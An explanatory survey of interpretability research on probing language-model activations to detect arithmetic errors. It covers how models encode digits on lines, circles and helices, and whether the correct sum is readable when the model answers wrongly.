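# Detecting arithmetic errors from a language model's internal activations

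## What the detectors read and what they predict

Language models make arithmetic mistakes, and a wrong sum in a written solution looks just like a right one. An arithmetic error detector is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations during a calculation and predicts whether the result is wrong. Suppose a model's input ends in 327+471= and the model is about to write 898 instead of the correct 798. A detector that reads only the activations at the equals sign can output "wrong" before the model writes the first digit.

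Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) built detectors of this kind for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* reports that they were over 90% accurate on a test set balanced between right and wrong sums. How informative such a figure is depends on what the detector has access to and which kind of error it was trained to predict.

### Inside the model at the equals sign

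A program called a tokenizer first splits a language model's input into tokens, which can be words, parts of words or single characters. Gemma's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, so 327+471= becomes eight tokens, the last of which is the equals sign. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta which several of the studies below use, has 32 layers and vectors with 4,096 entries.

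A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes an update and adds it on. If $h^{(0)}$ is the vector with which a token starts and $u^{(k)}$ is the update from layer $k$, then after layer $\ell$ the token's vector is

$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(0)} + u^{(1)} + u^{(2)} + \dots + u^{(\ell)}.$$

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Its value for one token at one layer, $h^{(\ell)}$, is an activation, also called a hidden state.

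When a layer updates the vector for one token, it can also use the vectors of earlier tokens, but not later ones. The activation at the equals sign can therefore contain information about both 327 and 471. The result is not yet in the text, so the activation can contain information about it only to the extent that the model has already begun to compute it. After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final token into a probability for every possible next token, and it picks the first digit of the answer from these probabilities. Most of the probes for sums read the activation at the equals sign because it is the last token before the result.

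Given a word problem, a language model usually writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before its final answer. Each step becomes part of the input for the next, so a wrong result in one step can become an operand in the next. In one problem that Sun and colleagues used, a baker has 771, 611, 505 and 758 pounds of four kinds of flour. The model gave the total as 2745 instead of 2645, a difference that a single error in a hundreds digit could explain.

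### What a probe is

A probe is a second, much smaller model that researchers train to predict some property from the activations of the first. The language model itself stays exactly as it was. For a yes-or-no property such as "this is wrong", the simplest probe in common use is logistic regression:

$$p(\text{wrong} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b).$$

Here $w$ holds one weight for each entry of the activation, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Training the probe finds values of $w$ and $b$ that give high scores to the wrong cases and low scores to the correct ones.

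Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, give a recipe that shows the whole procedure. They had a frozen model write solutions to 100 mathematics problems and compared each final answer with the reference, labelling a solution 1 if the answer was wrong and 0 if it was right. They then ran every problem and its solution through the model again and stored the activation at the last token, layer by layer. At each layer they rescaled the entries to a common range and chose $w$ and $b$ to minimise

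$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big] + \frac{1}{2C}\lVert w \rVert^2,$$

where $y_i$ is the label of solution $i$, $p_i$ is the probe's score for it, and $C$ is a constant, which they set to 0.1. The sum grows steeply when the probe gives a confident score to the wrong side. The last term holds the weights down, which is a sensible precaution with thousands of weights and only 100 examples.

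Yuan and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation on 100 examples to choose the layer with the highest average score. They then refitted the probe at that layer on all 100 examples and tested it on 200 problems not used in training. That test is the main evidence for the probe, because a probe with more weights than examples can fit almost any labels, including random ones, which makes its score on its own training data almost meaningless.

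A detector for single sums uses the same procedure with different data. Each example is one sum, the activation is taken at the equals sign, and the label indicates whether the model then wrote the wrong result.

The word "probe" comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which compares the classifiers to thermometers placed at many points in a network. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the practice itself to two 2015 papers that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. Alain and Bengio fitted one linear classifier at each layer of image-recognition networks, kept the classifiers from affecting the network, and measured each classifier's error on held-out images. In ResNet-50, a widely used image network, the error fell almost without interruption from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 near the output.

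Alain and Bengio point out that probes do better on deeper layers even though those layers contain no more information about the image. Each layer computes its output from its input, so it cannot add any. They explain that a probe measures how conveniently the network has arranged the information, rather than whether the information is present.

The text 327+471= determines the correct answer. If the model always writes its most probable next token, the text also determines what the model will write, so whether the answer will be wrong is settled before the first layer runs. For a probe at the equals sign to work, the early layers must first move information about the operands to that token. If the probe succeeds in a late layer, the model has processed the relevant information into a form that a very small classifier can read.

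A successful probe shows that activations differ in some regular way between the sums a model gets right and the sums it gets wrong. Belinkov stresses that a probe finds a correlation between activations and a property, and that the property may play no part in what the model does next. A successful probe is therefore not enough to establish that a model "knows" its sum is wrong.

Much of the earlier work on truth and falsehood used plain statements of fact. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network on activations from true and false sentences. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), they tested it each time on a topic they had left out of training. Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied simple, unambiguous statements in more detail in *The Geometry of Truth*. *Truth is Universal* (2024) reports that a linear classifier trained only on affirmative sentences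 failed on negated ones.

### Forthcoming, written and final-answer errors

"Error detection" can mean three different predictions in this literature, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

A forthcoming error is a wrong result that the model is about to write. The opening example is a case of this, since the input stops at 327+471= and contains no mistake. The label depends on the model as well as the sum, because another model given the same input may well write the correct answer, 798.

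A written error is a wrong value already in the text that the model is processing, such as the equation 5+8=16. It counts as a written error whoever put it there, though in experiments it is usually the researchers. The label depends only on the arithmetic, so researchers can assign it without running the model. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) studies written statements such as "37 + 15 = 52" and explicitly distinguishes its question from whether a model's own output is correct.

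A final-answer error is a property of a whole solution. Yuan and colleagues label a solution by its last line alone. A solution can end in a wrong answer even if all its arithmetic is correct, for example if it adds where it should have multiplied. It can also contain a wrong step and still end in the right answer if the model corrects the mistake later. Step accuracy can be much higher than answer accuracy. On the word problems of Sun and colleagues, 94.1% of the steps that Gemma wrote in the required format had the right result, yet the model solved only 29.6% of the problems. Part of that gap comes from badly formatted output, which the second figure counts as failure.

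There is good reason to doubt that success on one of these predictions is evidence of success on the others. In *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025), four small models added pairs of single-digit numbers without a mistake. The models then judged finished solutions in which the same wrong result appeared in both the equation and the conclusion (5+8=16, so Jane has 16 apples). Qwen-2.5-1.5B classified only about 12% of the test pairs correctly.

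The researchers traced the failure to a difference in layer depth. The components that check a solution sit in the middle layers and mostly compare one written number with another, so two matching 16s pass. A linear probe can read the correct sum only in higher layers, after the check. The experiment tested the models' written verdicts, and a probe might do better. Still, computing a sum and checking one appear to be separate processes in these models, so a detector that relies on traces of the computation is not guaranteed to work when a model is checking a sum.

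Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, offer a more direct test because they scored the same probe on two targets. They planted wrong values in multi-step arithmetic solutions and trained linear probes to tell the corrupted texts from clean ones. The probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.985 in every model. AUROC is the probability that a random wrong case scores higher than a random correct one, so 0.5 is chance. Goel and colleagues then took the corrupted texts alone and tested whether the same scores identified the cases in which the planted error had made the final answer wrong. On this second target, the AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.53, which is close to chance.

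Activations do hold some information about final answers. Yuan and colleagues trained their probes on final answers and report 0.956 on held-out problems for Qwen2.5-3B. Goel and colleagues trained theirs on a different question, and their probe for the instruction-tuned version of that model scored 0.51 on final answers. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different problems and defined failure differently, but it fits the view that a probe learns the distinction in its training labels and may not detect a related one.

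A probe can fail on a new task even when what it predicts stays the same. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict whether a model's answer to a question was wrong. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, they report that the probes carried over only between tasks that call for similar skills, such as recalling facts. A high score on planted errors is therefore not enough reason to expect a high score on errors the model is about to make, or the reverse, so a detector has to be tested on both.

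### Why researchers use arithmetic

Labels are the weak point of most work on error detection. Orgad and colleagues let their models answer freely, so a question about the capital of Connecticut might get a full sentence in reply. They had to use matching rules, or in one case another language model, to decide whether the answer was right. Arithmetic avoids most of this problem because a program can compute the true result of every step. When a detector's prediction differs from the label, one can be fairly sure that the detector is wrong.

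Researchers can also generate as many sums as their computing resources allow, which matters because even a small model gets most of them right. Sun and colleagues ran Gemma on 319,972 additions with results below 1,000 and collected 3,329 wrong answers, about one in a hundred. At that rate, a fixed set of a few thousand questions would yield only a few dozen errors for training a probe. All but one of Gemma's errors involved the hundreds digit, so a detector for this model can focus on the first digit of the result.

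Researchers can plant written errors themselves instead of waiting for the model to fail. Goel and colleagues generated 500 problems from a single random seed and turned them into 1,400 solutions, some clean and some with a planted mistake, such as a result that was off by one, ten times too large, or computed with the wrong operation. For probing, they paired clean and corrupted texts that had the same question and structure but differed in the planted value. Any consistent difference between the two sets of activations must then come from that value, though it may reflect a superficial feature such as the number of digits. To guard against this, they also trained probes on four types of mistake and tested them on the fifth, where AUROC stayed above 0.91 for every model and type.

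Poulis and colleagues also varied difficulty, using equations with one, two or three operations. They found that the separation between true and false statements emerges in later layers for arithmetic than for simple facts, and that probes become less reliable as judging a statement requires more intermediate results. A single three-digit addition is at the easy end of that scale.

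## How digits are encoded and which probes can read them

To flag an error when a model is about to answer 327+471= with 898 instead of 798, a probe needs the activation at the equals sign to differ between a first digit of 8 and a first digit of 7. A very small probe can detect that difference only if its form matches how the model represents numbers. Researchers have found numbers represented along lines, on circles and on helices. A badly matched probe can have near-zero accuracy even when a better matched one is right 90% of the time.

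### Lines, circles and helices

The simplest arrangement would be a number line, a direction in the space of activations along which larger numbers lie further out. Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, looked for one in two of Meta's Llama 2 models and in Mistral 7B, an open model from the French company Mistral. They asked the models for the sum of two numbers with two to ten digits each, and fitted a regression from the activation $h$ to the logarithm of a number $x$:

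$$\min_{w,b}\ \sum_i \big(\log_2 x_i - w\cdot h_i - b\big)^2 + \lambda \lVert w\rVert^2, \qquad \lambda = 0.1.$$

At every layer, the predictions correlated strongly with the true values, but fewer than half came within 1% of them. Even 1% is a wide margin for error detection, because around 798 it runs from 790 to 806, which includes numbers with different hundreds digits.

When Zhu and colleagues pushed the activations of Mistral 7B along the line in layers 14 to 19, the model wrote a larger number 73% of the time. This shows that the line affects what the model writes, but a detector has to be more precise and distinguish numbers such as 798 and 898.

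Models' mistakes suggest that they encode numbers digit by digit rather than as positions on a line. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) reports that a model asked for 132+238+324+139, which is 833, is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. If the model held the sum as a position on a line, we would expect near misses. When Llama 3 8B added between four and eight numbers in the paper's tests, about 80% of its wrong answers had a single wrong digit, often not the last one.

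They therefore looked for each digit separately. Their probe assigns digit $t$ a point on a circle,

$$\text{circle}(t) = \big[\cos(2\pi t/10),\ \sin(2\pi t/10)\big],$$

and fits a matrix $P$ with two rows so that $Ph$ lands as close as possible to the right point. The function atan2 then turns the two coordinates into an angle, and the angle gives the digit. A three-digit number needs three such probes.

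Levy and Geva trained their probes on 1,800 of the numbers up to 2,000 and tested them on the other 200. Averaged over all but the earliest layers, the probes got every digit right for 91% of the numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. A probe using a single circle with 2,000 positions, one for each whole number, was right less than 1% of the time, and probes using bases other than ten were mostly right 20% of the time or less. Mistral's tokenizer splits numbers into digits, but Llama's has one token for each number up to 999, so base-ten circles are not just a by-product of single-digit tokens.

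To test whether the model uses the circles, Levy and Geva moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle while Llama processed a prompt such as 375+0=. Flipping the tens digit of 375 should make the model write 325. The model wrote exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and came close by their measure in about half. An equivalent shift along a number line produced the intended number less than 1% of the time. The circles therefore affect the model's output, but the low exact rate may mean that the model also holds other copies of the number that the edit did not change.

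One of Zhu and colleagues' own results also fits a digit-by-digit account. While Mistral 7B was adding 5678 and 1234, they replaced the activation at the 5 with one from a run on 9999. The model answered 10912, which is 9678+1234, so the replacement had changed only the thousands digit of the first number.

Lines and circles can coexist. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, fitted both at once to the activation $h_a$ at a number $a$ between 0 and 99:

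$$h_a = C\,\Big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\Big]^{\top}, \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100.$$

The first entry puts the number on a line, and each cosine and sine pair puts it on a circle that repeats every $T$ numbers. For 37, the position on the circle of period 10 depends only on the last digit, 7, and the position on the circle of period 2 depends only on the number being odd. The circle of period 100 separates 37 from 47. A line combined with one circle traces a helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the full structure a generalized helix. $C$ is a fitted matrix that maps these nine values to the activation.

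Researchers tested the helix fit in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They gave the model a sum with the wrong first number, overwrote the activation at that number, and measured how much the model's score for the intended answer rose. The true activation for the intended number raised the score by 8.34, and the helix's nine-dimensional approximation of it raised the score by 7.21. An approximation using the nine directions in which the activations vary most raised it by 6.13, and one using a nine-term polynomial raised it by 3.09. The helix did worse than those nine directions on some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, so it is probably only part of how the model represents numbers.

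An error detector reads the activations at the equals sign, where the relevant number is the result rather than an operand. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that a helix in $a+b$ fits these activations too. In *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), Feucht, Haklay and colleagues trained separate linear probes at the same position in Llama-3.1-8B to predict $\sin(2\pi(a+b)/T)$ and $\cos(2\pi(a+b)/T)$ for every period $T$ up to 150. The probes worked reliably for periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100.

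Feucht and colleagues then used these probes, trained only on sums, to change the model's answers to calendar questions. For "four months after March" the model adds 4 and 3, so changing the internal sum from 7 to 6 should turn July into June. At layer 18, these edits shifted the answers towards the chosen targets for months, weekdays and hours, so the circles influence what the model writes even on a task the probes were not trained on. However, the edits needed circles ten times their natural size, which suggests that later layers also use other information.

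### The hundreds digit in Gemma 2 2B

Sun and colleagues looked for the same geometry in Gemma, the model they built their detectors for. They sampled 800 additions with three-digit operands and sums below 1,000, and collected the model's activations at the equals sign in every layer. They plotted the activations using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, and coloured each point by the hundreds digit of the correct sum.

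At layer 15, points for different digits were mixed. By layer 25, points with the same digit had formed clusters arranged around a circle. The layer 15 plot shows only that the digit is not among the main ways in which the activations differ there. A probe, which is designed to look for the digit, could still find it in a direction that the plot leaves out.

Sun and colleagues compared four probes, each of which takes an activation $h$ and predicts a digit $\hat y$. Linear regression computes one weighted sum and rounds it to the nearest integer:

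$$\hat y = \text{round}(w\cdot h + b).$$

Its training follows Zhu and colleagues, with the same penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$ on the weights.

Ten-way logistic regression gives each digit its own weight vector and picks the digit with the highest score:

$$\hat y = \arg\max_{i}\ (w_i\cdot h), \qquad \text{loss} = -\log\frac{e^{w_y\cdot h}}{\sum_i e^{w_i\cdot h}}.$$

This loss, the cross-entropy, is small when the true digit $y$ scores well above the others. It ignores the order of the digits, so it does not in itself penalize mistaking a 7 for a 2 more than mistaking it for an 8.

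The circular probe projects the activation onto a plane and reads off an angle:

$$\theta = \text{atan2}(w_1\cdot h,\ w_2\cdot h), \qquad \hat y = \frac{10\,\theta}{2\pi}.$$

This probe uses the smooth $\ell_1$ loss, which is $e^2/2$ when the error $e$ is smaller than 1 and $|e| - 1/2$ when it is larger. The probe is trained directly on the digit, whereas Levy and Geva trained theirs to predict a point on the circle. The loss therefore treats 9.9 and 0 as almost ten apart, even though they are neighbours on the circle. This should do little harm here, because two three-digit numbers add up to at least 200 and the hundreds digits therefore run only from 2 to 9.

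The MLP probe, a small neural network, passes the activation through 512 hidden units before it scores the digits:

$$\hat y = \arg\max_i\ \big(W_2^{\top}\,\text{ReLU}(W_1^{\top}h + b_1) + b_2\big)_i.$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, which lets the MLP probe capture patterns that no weighted sum can. The MLP is also trained with cross-entropy loss. For each entry of the activation, it has 512 weights in its first layer alone, while logistic regression has ten and the circular probe has two.

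### Reading the digit the model will write

Sun and colleagues first tested whether probes could predict the hundreds digit that Gemma went on to write, whether or not it was correct. They assembled 800 sums, balanced across the eight possible digits and between right and wrong answers, and trained each probe on 70% of them. Guessing would be right about one time in eight.

The accuracy of the logistic, circular and MLP probes rose with depth and levelled off at about 92% in the last four or five layers. The accuracy of linear regression stayed low in every layer. Sun and colleagues found the same pattern when they mixed in subtractions and when they used operands of up to 99,999. The three successful probes also exceeded 90% accuracy on Phi-3, a 3.8-billion-parameter model from Microsoft with a different tokenizer.

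The 92% is more informative on this balanced set than it would be on ordinary sums. Gemma gets almost all ordinary sums right, so a probe that read only the correct digit would nearly always match the written digit too. On this set it would match only about half the time, so the probes must have been reading information about what the model was going to write.

Logistic probes should work at least at the very end of the network, because the model chooses its next token in nearly the same way. It multiplies the final activation by one weight vector per token and favours the token with the highest score. Apart from a rescaling step, this is logistic regression with the whole vocabulary as its classes. A logistic probe on the final activation could in principle use the model's ten weight vectors for the digits and match its output almost perfectly. The 92% is therefore a lower bound on what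 the activation contains, and reflects how much a probe can learn from 560 examples.

The circular probe provides evidence about the encoding that the logistic probe cannot. It uses only a two-dimensional projection of the activation, yet it performs as well as a network with hundreds of times more weights. Two dimensions must therefore hold most of the information the larger probes use to recognise the digit. Sun and colleagues take this as support for a circular encoding, and the result and the plot for layer 25 together make a reasonable case for one.

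### Why one weighted sum is not enough

The failure of the regression that Sun and colleagues call "the linear probe" doesn't mean that linear methods can't read digits. A circle with no noise shows why. If each digit $d$ is at an angle of $36d$ degrees, the ten digits are evenly spaced, and each has a horizontal coordinate $\cos(36d°)$ and a vertical coordinate $\sin(36d°)$.

Linear regression has to turn this position into a single value. If it uses the horizontal axis alone, digits 1 and 9 both come out at 0.81, and 2 and 8 both at 0.31. No later scaling or rounding can separate them. It can do better by combining both axes, and the least-squares solution is

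$$\hat y = 4.5 - \cos(36d°) - 3.08\,\sin(36d°).$$

| Digit | Horizontal | Vertical | Best regression output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.95 | 1.3 |
| 3 | −0.31 | 0.95 | 1.9 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.59 | 3.5 |
| 5 | −1.00 | 0.00 | 5.5 |
| 6 | −0.81 | −0.59 | 7.1 |
| 7 | −0.31 | −0.95 | 7.7 |
| 8 | 0.31 | −0.95 | 7.1 |
| 9 | 0.81 | −0.59 | 5.5 |

Although the linear probe's output has a correlation of about 0.80 with the digit, rounding it gives the wrong answer for at least nine of the ten digits. Digits 1 and 3 share an output value, as do 6 and 8, because the digits lie on a circle and points with the same output lie on a straight line, which can cross the circle twice.

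Ten weight vectors, one per digit, can recover every digit without any nonlinear transformation of the activation. The vector for digit $i$ points from the centre of the circle towards that digit's place on it. Its score for an activation at digit $d$ is $\cos(36(d-i)°)$, which is 1 when $i=d$ and at most 0.81 otherwise, so the highest score identifies the correct digit. For an activation at 1, the vector for 1 scores 1.00, those for 0 and 2 score 0.81, and the one for 9 scores 0.31.

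A linear classifier that scores each digit separately can read the digit from the activation, but a linear regression that predicts the digit as one number fails. Both use only weighted sums of the activation's entries, but the classifier computes ten sums, one for each digit, and compares them.

The example does not fully explain the Gemma results. Using only the digits 2 to 9 leaves a gap in the circle, and the best regression on a perfect circle would get four of the eight digits right. Noise probably explains some of the remaining failure, since a regression's output must be within half a unit of the true digit, while a classifier only has to rank that digit first. Real activations may also contain more circles and a line, which would help a regression.

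### Sine-wave probes and what earlier probes missed

The same mismatch between probe and geometry affected estimates of how precisely models represent whole numbers. Zhu and colleagues had tried a neural network with 256 hidden units in place of their regression, but it did no better, so the representations themselves might have been imprecise. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* that the imprecision came from the probes.

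They studied input embeddings, the vectors with which tokens enter the first layer, in models that have one token for each number from 0 to 999. Each number then has exactly one vector. An ordinary classifier with 1,000 independent weight vectors is useless here, because it cannot learn the weights for a number that is missing from its training data. Kadlčík and colleagues tied the classes together with sine waves:

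$$\text{scores}(x) = (W_{\text{out}}S)^{\top}(W_{\text{in}}x).$$

$S$ is a fixed table of sine and cosine waves evaluated at every number from 0 to 999, and the two $W$ matrices are learned. The waves vary smoothly from one number to the next, so once the probe has learned how they relate to the embeddings, it has usable weight vectors even for numbers missing from its training data.

This probe was almost perfectly accurate on held-out numbers in nearly all the models, which came from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families and ranged from one billion to about 70 billion parameters. It beat regressions on the number and on its logarithm, as well as a similar classifier based on binary digits. When Kadlčík and colleagues trained the probes on random vectors and on shuffled embeddings, accuracy fell to zero, so the probe's built-in waves alone are not enough to produce the result.

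They also slightly improved the arithmetic of the smallest Llama 3 model. The probe misread only 0, 4, 977 and 999 in that model. After they adjusted the embeddings of those four numbers to fit the common pattern, the error rate on additions involving them fell from 17.6% to 13.0%.

Embeddings are only the starting point, and a detector reads activations deeper in the network. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, extended the work to every layer of six models. Their new probe learns the waves themselves. It gives each candidate number $n$ the score

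$$\text{score}(n) = \sum_j a_j \sin(\phi_j + f_j n)\,(W_{\text{in}}h)_j,$$

where the amplitude $a_j$, phase $\phi_j$ and frequency $f_j$ of every wave are all trainable, and it predicts the number with the highest score. Štefánik and colleagues took the activations from ordinary text such as recipes, medical codes and word problems, and tested on numbers that the probe had not met in training. Probes trained on natural text also coped better with a change of context than those trained on synthetic sums.

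In the comparison across layers, both versions of the sine-wave probe exceeded 80% accuracy in all but two cases, and 90% in most. Performance was weakest in the first and last layers, where the models spread numerical information over many more features. A probe trained on all layers but one was close to 100% accurate on the missing layer if it was an intermediate one. These figures are for numbers already in the text, and do not imply that a result the model has yet to write is readable at the same depth.

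The choice of probe matters because an unsuitable one can make it seem that a model has discarded information it still holds. Štefánik and colleagues compared the sine-wave probe with TunedLens, a general-purpose tool that translates an intermediate activation into predicted tokens. They used numbers long enough to need several tokens and tried to read the earlier pieces from the activation at the last token. In a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the sine-wave probe identified the piece just before the last with 99% accuracy. TunedLens was only about 50% accurate and could not read pieces more than two tokens back.

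A low score may be due to the probe, so Zhu and colleagues' accuracy of under 50% is best treated as a lower bound. The newer results do not directly replace it, because Zhu and colleagues used much longer numbers and older models.

### How universal the pattern is

Štefánik and colleagues describe these representations as almost perfectly universal. For each pair of eight models, they compared the similarities between number embeddings in one model with those in the other. Every pair agreed more closely on numbers than on a random sample of other tokens. They also ranked the wave frequencies in each model by strength and found that all the models had the same top 63. They chose 63 because it was the largest cutoff at which agreement was perfect, so that figure is less informative than the contrast with ordinary tokens, which showed no such agreement.

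At least one model is an exception. Kadlčík and colleagues found that the embeddings of OLMo 2 32B, from the Allen Institute for AI, have little regular wave structure, and their probe did poorly on this model. The model still made mistakes on only 0.05% of additions, so accurate arithmetic doesn't require clean waves in the embeddings. Štefánik and colleagues left out models above 30 billion parameters for lack of hardware, which would exclude OLMo 2 32B.

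Shared frequencies are also weaker evidence than they appear. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every language model examined and in word vectors that predate such models. The same peaks appear in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text, even though such a count contains no learned representation.

They then tested whether a linear classifier could read a number's last digit from its embedding. They trained several networks of about 300 million parameters on the same text and scored the classifiers so that 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The Transformer, the design used in Gemma and Llama, scored 85. An LSTM, an older design that processes text one token at a time, scored at chance, although its peak at period 10 was larger than the Transformer's.

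Fu and colleagues explain this with a short calculation. Group the $N$ numbers by last digit and average the embeddings in each group. If $\Phi_{10}$ is the total strength of the waves that repeat every ten numbers, and $S_B$ measures how far the ten averages spread around their common mean, then

$$\operatorname{Tr}(S_B) = \Phi_{10}/N.$$

The equation does not include the spread of individual numbers around their own group's average. This spread can be so wide that the groups overlap completely, no matter how strong the wave is. A peak at period 10 is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a linear classifier to read the last digit.

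Linear probes should be able to read the last digit in established language models, since Fu and colleagues report nearly perfect linear classification in models from 124 million to 671 billion parameters. But their LSTM results show that plotting frequencies or principal components is no substitute for testing the probe on held-out numbers.

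## Whether the correct answer is present when the model gets it wrong

One way to detect an error is to read two digits from the activation, the one the model is about to write and the one it should write, and to flag the sum if they differ. Probes can read the digit Gemma is about to write. But if Gemma is about to answer 327+471= with 898, this method works only if the activation at the equals sign also contains some trace of the correct 7.

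### Reading the true digit

Sun and colleagues looked for a trace of the correct answer using the same 800 sums, training and test split, and four probes. They changed only the labels, from the hundreds digit that Gemma wrote to the hundreds digit of the true sum. As before, the logistic, circular and MLP probes exceeded 90% accuracy in the late layers, and tests with Phi-3, subtractions and longer operands gave similar results.

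Half of Gemma's answers in this set are wrong, and every wrong answer has the wrong hundreds digit. A probe that read only the written digit would therefore score just 50%. Let $c$ be a probe's accuracy on the sums Gemma gets right and $w$ its accuracy on the sums Gemma gets wrong. An overall accuracy of at least 90% means that

$$\frac{c+w}{2} \ge 0.90, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w \ge 1.80 - c \ge 0.80,$$

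because $c$ cannot exceed 1. The test set has 240 sums, so 90% accuracy allows 24 misses. Even if all 24 were among the 120 or so wrong answers, the probe would still have found the correct digit for 96 of them.

### Could the probe be doing the addition?

The operands alone determine the correct answer. If the activation still contains 327 and 471, a probe could in principle learn to add them, and its success would not be evidence that Gemma had computed 798. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) makes the general point that if an activation preserves the whole input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from it.

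Sun and colleagues tested whether the probes for the true sum were adding the operands themselves. They trained MLP probes to read the operands' digits at layer 5, and accuracy ranged from 88% for the tens digit of the first operand to 100% for the ones digit of the second. The probes for the true sum became accurate only in much deeper layers. Sun and colleagues argue that if those probes were adding the operands, they should have succeeded wherever the operands were readable.

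They think the probes are more likely to be refining partial, noisy information about the result than recovering a clean copy of the correct answer. That information would already be in the residual stream, though the model itself may fail to decode it fully.

The layer 5 test is weaker than it looks. Each operand probe had labels for the single digit it had to learn. A probe for the sum has labels only for the sum, so it would have to learn both how to read the operand digits and how to combine them. There are 36 possible pairs of hundreds digits and 100 possible pairs of tens digits, and the probe has 560 examples. It could easily fail to learn addition from so few, even if it could read the operands perfectly. The six operand probes also make mistakes, and if their errors are independent, they get all six digits right in only about 78% of sums.

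A probe in a late layer might not have to do the whole addition, because Gemma has already done much of it by then and the first digit may depend on one remaining carry. In 327+471, the tens digits add up to 9, so the first digit depends on whether 7+1 reaches 10. A test at layer 5 cannot establish whether the operands' ones digits are still readable at layer 25, but if they are, a flexible probe could compute that carry itself.

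The circular probe provides a better reply to the objection, because it also exceeded 90% and can compute very little. Suppose that two operand digits are at angles $\alpha$ and $\beta$ on their circles. The horizontal coordinate of their sum is then

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta,$$

which requires multiplying the coordinates of one digit by those of the other. The circular probe takes two weighted sums and an angle, so it cannot do this multiplication. If the operands were on number lines instead, a weighted sum could add them, but then linear regression should have worked too, and it did not. Most likely the model had already combined the operands before the probe read the activation.

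### What a wrong digit gives away

A probe might also find the correct digit indirectly. Suppose Gemma's wrong hundreds digits are nearly always off by one. If a probe can decode an 8 and detect that it is wrong, the correct digit is almost certainly 7 or 9.

There is some reason to expect errors of this kind. A model that writes one digit at a time has to commit to the hundreds digit before it writes the others, so it must anticipate any carry. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, argue that models look only one column ahead. That is enough unless the tens digits add up to exactly 9, when the carry depends on the ones digits as well. They tested Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, an earlier and larger model than the one Sun and colleagues used, on 100 sums of each type:

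| Tens digits add up to | Carry from the ones | Example | First digit correct, Gemma 7B | First digit correct, Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 9 | No | 231+124=355 | 100% | 100% |
| Less than 9 | Yes | 236+125=361 | 99% | 100% |
| More than 9 | No | 252+163=415 | 99% | 100% |
| Exactly 9 | Yes | 246+155=401 | 81% | 77% |
| Exactly 9 | No | 256+142=398 | 86% | 71% |

A missed carry in 246+155 makes the first digit one too low, and an invented carry in 256+142 makes it one too high. Writing 898 for 327+471 would be an invented carry.

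Sun and colleagues do not report the size or direction of Gemma's digit errors, but they found that the tens digit was also wrong in about two thirds of the errors. Carry mistakes could explain this, since a model that wrongly carries a 1 into the tens column of 256+142 may well write 408 instead of 398.

If all the errors were off by one, the 90% would be much less impressive. The correct hundreds digits in this set run from 2 to 9, so when a written 2 is wrong, the correct digit must be 3, and when a written 9 is wrong, it must be 8. For the other six digits, a probe could guess between the two neighbours. If half the answers for each written digit are wrong, this probe would find the correct digit for 62.5% of the wrong answers and score 81% overall. To reach 90%, it would have to choose the right neighbour about 73% of the time. It could do that without any information about the particular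 sum if 73% of the errors went in the same direction.

This route requires the probe to detect that the digit is wrong, which late activations may well make possible. Kadlčík and colleagues found that two small models, OLMo 2 1B and Llama 3 1B, tended to give the token they wrote a lower probability when the answer was wrong. The final activation determines these probabilities, so when a model wrongly writes 8, the correct 7 may be present in that activation, but only as a strong second choice.

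The circular probe again limits how much this explanation can account for. On the circle, the shifts from 8 to 7 and from 3 to 2 are in exactly opposite directions, so a general "this is wrong" signal that corrected one digit would push the other further from its correct value, though an MLP probe doesn't have this restriction.

Baeumel and colleagues also found evidence against the presence of the correct answer. They trained linear probes on 4,500 sums to predict each digit of the true result just before the model wrote the first digit. In Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B, accuracy for the ones digit stayed below 24% in every layer. The probes also predicted the true first digit poorly when the tens digits added up to 9, the case in which the models make their mistakes.

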